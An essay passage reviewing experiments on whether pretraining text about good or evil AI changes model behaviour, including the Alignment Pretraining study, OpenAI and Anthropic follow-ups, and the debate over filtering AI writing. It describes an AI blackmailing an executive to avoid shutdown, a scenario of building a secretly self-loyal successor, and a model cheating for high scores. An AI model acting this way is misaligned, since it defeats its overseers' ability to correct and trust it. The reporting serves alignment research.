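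They would then generate, say, 100 stories for each question and keep them all. The prompt should require each story to reveal the answer, as the Oscar scenes did, because many free-form chronicles will never mention unemployment. The forecast is the share of stories in which the event happens. They should compare it with a probability the same model gives directly and with a simple baseline that uses only how often such events have happened before.

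A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, a treaty collapsed in 54.5% of a model's chronicles, while sober forecasters gave the collapse a 5% chance. If one in twenty such treaties collapses, the chronicles' average score is 0.29 and the sober forecasters' is 0.05. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than the chronicles.

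The number of questions matters more than the number of stories. A hundred stories about Best Actor show precisely what GPT-4 tends to write, but they provide only one outcome to check it against. If the difference between two methods' scores typically varies by 0.2 from question to question, detecting an average difference of 0.05 takes about 60 unrelated questions. Five Oscars from one ceremony are too few, and they may be related, since voters who like a film may reward it in several categories.

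Stories could fail this test and still contain usable information. If treaties collapse in a model's stories about eleven times as often as they should, a forecaster can correct for the excess. The experimenters would work out the correction on half of the questions and score it on the other half. The correction would help only if the stories exaggerate consistently and endangered treaties collapse in them more often than safe ones.

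## Whether writing about AI changes how later models behave

A story about AI may affect later models even if it was worthless as a forecast. Turner argues that such stories teach models to misbehave. Testing this requires models whose training data differs only in what it includes about AI. Vintage models are unsuitable because their training data also lacks everything else written since their cutoff.

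### The alignment pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, for roughly $35,000 each. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a stage called midtraining. One model trained on the unfiltered text, and another on a version with most of the writing about AI removed. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's extra documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

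The filter used word lists to remove any document that mentioned a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, an AI company, or a term such as "RLHF" (a post-training method). It also removed documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers replaced it by repeating some of the remaining text.

For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 turned AI safety blogs, podcast transcripts and a textbook into 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its own successor. It can give up its own preferences and build the successor with the goals its developers asked for, or it can build one that appears to follow the developers' goals but is secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned because it works against what the developers intended.

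Other models then wrote the extra documents, which included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. For each of the 2,671 scenarios from blogs and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the bad choice and about as many in which it makes the good one. They wrote none for the 1,503 textbook scenarios, which therefore test whether an effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues tested the base models, gave them all the same post-training and tested them again, this time with an instruction that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. They also trained versions with the extra documents added only at the very end, where they made up half of an additional billion tokens.

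| Share of misaligned choices | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as found | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI writing filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
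| Good examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Good examples throughout training cut the odds of a misaligned choice in the covered scenarios by a factor of about eight, while bad examples raised the odds by about a quarter. The benefit of good examples extended to the textbook scenarios and mostly remained after post-training. But the models trained with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

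### What complicates the result

The unfiltered base model made the misaligned choice 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This only weakly supports the idea that ordinary web text had taught it to behave like a villain. The filtered model did clearly better than guessing, although its training text contained very little about AI. It may have relied on how people and institutions behave in the rest of that text. The filter also removed neutral and friendly writing about AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show the effect of the hostile writing alone.

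Bad examples spread through training made no difference on the held-out scenarios, and after post-training that model behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct a kind of behaviour that the model has already learned about, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But bad examples at the end of training raised the held-out rate from 40% to 68%, and that model was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. It was trained on about half a billion tokens of bad examples, less than a tenth as many as the model that had them throughout.

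Nobody has a good explanation for this. The order of the training data evidently matters, but chance may also have contributed. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their error margins cover variation in question wording, not variation between runs.

An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* shows how much the results depend on the setup. It used fewer synthetic documents and added the good ones to filtered text. The misaligned share rose from 41% to 61% with bad examples and fell from 41% to 4% with good ones. The draft also claimed that a little extra training on harmless quiz questions and Python code returned some models to their misalignment rates from before post-training. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with far more data. They withdrew the claim and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

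Tice and colleagues also tested some public models of similar size. With the same instruction, OLMo 2 made the misaligned choice 8% of the time, slightly less often than their model trained on examples of good AI behavior. OLMo 2's training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a developer can reach a similar score without adding large numbers of such examples to the training text.

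Training on text about well-behaved AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained all four models separately on subtly dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, and every model became broadly misaligned each time. After the financial advice, the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

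### Larger models and harder tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the good documents from the Tice experiment, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

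On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In conversations, however, the copies trained on good and on bad documents scored about the same on most tests, and both matched or beat the copy trained on neither. When the tests involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, the three copies had nearly the same average scores. One possible reason is that training on documents about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent for a model, however the stories end. OpenAI also suggested that such documents might only make a model better at detecting that it is being tested.

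Anthropic got more encouraging results from a different training method. It had found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. In the version retold in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI reads a company's email and learns that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

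The researchers then trained base models on machine-written stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Even 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, and a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the other documents. Many showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations while a narrator described its thoughts. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

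Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about good AI helped, but they never trained a Claude without the stories about evil AI, so their experiments don't establish that those stories were the main cause. The good stories might have worked by teaching the model something it lacked rather than by outweighing the evil ones. Chats in which an assistant advises people on their own ethical dilemmas were a more efficient remedy than stories. Three million tokens of these chats cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three staged scenarios.

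The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. The documents in OpenAI's experiment were about AI systems in general, and nothing in the later training supported them. Anthropic described a particular character and then trained the model to act like it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how much later training matters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. In some documents the clerks follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and in others they hire the cheapest crew. The models were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had described charter-following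 clerks, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they had described clerks who hired the cheapest crew.

So what a model reads can determine which motive it learns when the practice examples fit more than one. But when Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew, the rate at which the first model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, even though it had read 190 million tokens about the charter. Reading was also an unreliable way to teach rules that didn't appear in the practice. When every practice example followed the charter, the largest model obeyed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about them.

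An Anthropic experiment from 2025 had already produced similar results. As the AI Futures Project describes it, researchers trained Claude on fake articles and blog posts saying that Claude often cheats to get high scores, and it then cheated more. Even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project concludes that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, and expects that influence to shrink as companies spend more on post-training.

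A reader of that post replied that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation its post-training didn't cover. The blackmail case is a fairly good example. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's related concern that the problem could get much worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman AI, since human writing about superhuman AI is far more hostile. None of these experiments tested a model that had reason to see itself that way.

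### Stories written to order

The AI Futures Project ended its argument by asking why, if bad stories really make bad AI, nobody was writing a million good ones to make good AI. Scott Alexander, who worked on the post, meant this as a joke. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reprints the grant announcement in which he later awarded Aaron Silverbook $5,000 towards about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well.

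Silverbook explained the plan on a funding page titled *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. AI models wrote the novels, which retell books that are out of copyright. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a kind AI companion who, according to the progress report *Silicon Morality Plays*, doesn't turn evil in the third act. Silverbook borrowed the plots because the models were bad at ending stories at the right point.

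For a second collection, he and his colleagues generated 40,000 stories about benevolent, angel-like helpers in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Turner and a colleague came up with the approach, which was meant to avoid the word "AI" and everything models associate with it. The helpers have a made-up name that appears nowhere else in the training text, and a developer can later tell a model that it is one of them. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to dramatise, because a story about not being racist, for example, seems to need a racist character.

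Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of fiction, with 5,219 retold classics and 28,872 stories about the helpers. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents written for the scenarios. A model trained on the helper stories and then told it was a helper made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. But the AI writing had also been filtered out of these models' training data, which lowers the rate by itself, so it is unclear how much the stories contributed.

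Tice and colleagues suspect that novels spend too many words on scenery and other characters, and that their own documents resembled the test much more closely. Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the result "mildly positive" but is more pessimistic than before about using fiction to shape a model's character. It proposes trying something as simple and repetitive as cartoons for toddlers, and warns that a working chatbot that believes it is an angel could become confused about what it is.

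Anthropic's stories did help, possibly because they explained the characters' reasons and came with documents about the same character. They were also used to train more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature mattered, and think any stories about kind, ethical AI might have been enough.

Other groups have applied the idea to their own causes. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offered $5,000 in prizes for writing in which AI protects animals and other non-human beings, and its organisers plan to offer the collected texts to AI companies as training data. *Selected Stories*, a dataset from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, already includes six prize-winning entries from a similar competition, Hyperstition for Good. If companies accept such material, the character of future models could depend partly on who submits stories.

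People who commission stories from a model may also get messages they didn't ask for. Silverbook's venture, Hyperstition AI, held a contest for AI-written fiction in 2026. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News post by networked, quotes Gwern Branwen's comment that a large fraction of the stories can be read as allegories about powerless chatbots that deserve more freedom. Most of the judges hadn't noticed. A useful check would be whether readers find as many such allegories in stories written by people. If they don't, a company that trains models on this kind of AI-written fiction may be teaching them that chatbots are treated unfairly.

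### Whether such a model tells different stories

The experiments measured what models choose, and sometimes what they say in conversation or do in a task. None compared the plots of stories about AI written by the models from the Tice experiment. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that between one and ten people work full time in this research area.

The plots probably changed, at least in the base models, since the good documents included science fiction in which an AI resists temptation. But a model's choices may not match what it writes. After the 2% change in its practice examples, the largest model in the shipping experiment usually hired the cheapest crew, yet it still described the charter accurately and wrote that it preferred following rules to making a profit. A model could also write about treacherous machines and still make honest choices, as many human novelists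 do.

Tice and colleagues have published their models, so anyone with modest computing power could run the comparison suggested for talkie and its modern twin on them. This would mean generating a thousand continuations from each base model and counting how many end in betrayal. With samples that large, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.5 percentage points between two models. Repeating the count after post-training would show whether any difference lasts.

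### The dispute over filtering AI writing

If writing about dangerous AI makes models worse, developers could leave it out of the training text. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering out "AI doom" data, but says this might make models less capable. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, calls for companies to filter out a huge amount of AI safety writing and fiction about hostile AI, and to add millions of documents about AI that helps and protects people. It argues that even a slight improvement would be worthwhile because the method is cheap.

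One objection to filtering this writing out of training data is that much of it consists of real warnings. The warnings would still be on the web, but many people now learn about a subject by asking a chatbot. A model that has never read about AI deceiving its makers can't explain the danger to a legislator, and would be a poor assistant to researchers working on it.

The filter in the Tice experiment removed a wide range of text, including a news report about a public discussion of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University, a podcast transcript in which a guest imagined endless war between humans and an equally intelligent species, and any article that named OpenAI or Anthropic. Tice and colleagues aimed to catch everything relevant, and they say a commercial developer would need a more precise filter. But even a precise filter would have trouble separating harmful predictions from useful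 warnings, because the same text is often both.

DeepMind's answer is to train a separate version of the model, under stricter safeguards, to assist with safety research. This would help the researchers but not the public. A better answer is that filtering added little in experiments. When Tice and colleagues added good examples to filtered text, the model made misaligned choices 7% of the time after post-training, compared with 9% when they added them to unfiltered text. They point out that their good documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and explain why it is tempting, so a model can learn about the danger and the right response together. They would still consider removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

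Flooding can also mislead, because a model trained on millions of invented reports of well-behaved AI may describe AI as safer than it is, or trust another AI system that it is supposed to check. Neither the Tice experiment nor the two companies' studies measured this. Anthropic made its stories clearly fictional, which should reduce the risk, but the synthetic documents in the Tice experiment included news articles and research papers about events that never happened. Putting such texts on the public web, as the title of Silverbook's funding page proposes, would also expose human readers to them. A developer who adds them to training data privately can label them and remove them later.

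Hardly anyone in this dispute wants people to stop writing about AI's dangers. The LessWrong post rejects the idea as unrealistic and harmful to safety work, and the AI Futures Project calls its own scenarios "a drop in the ocean". The amounts of text in the Tice experiment support that description. The bad examples that raised the misaligned share by six points came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as about 40,000 novels. Half a billion tokens had a far larger effect when they came last, but developers choose the text used at that stage.
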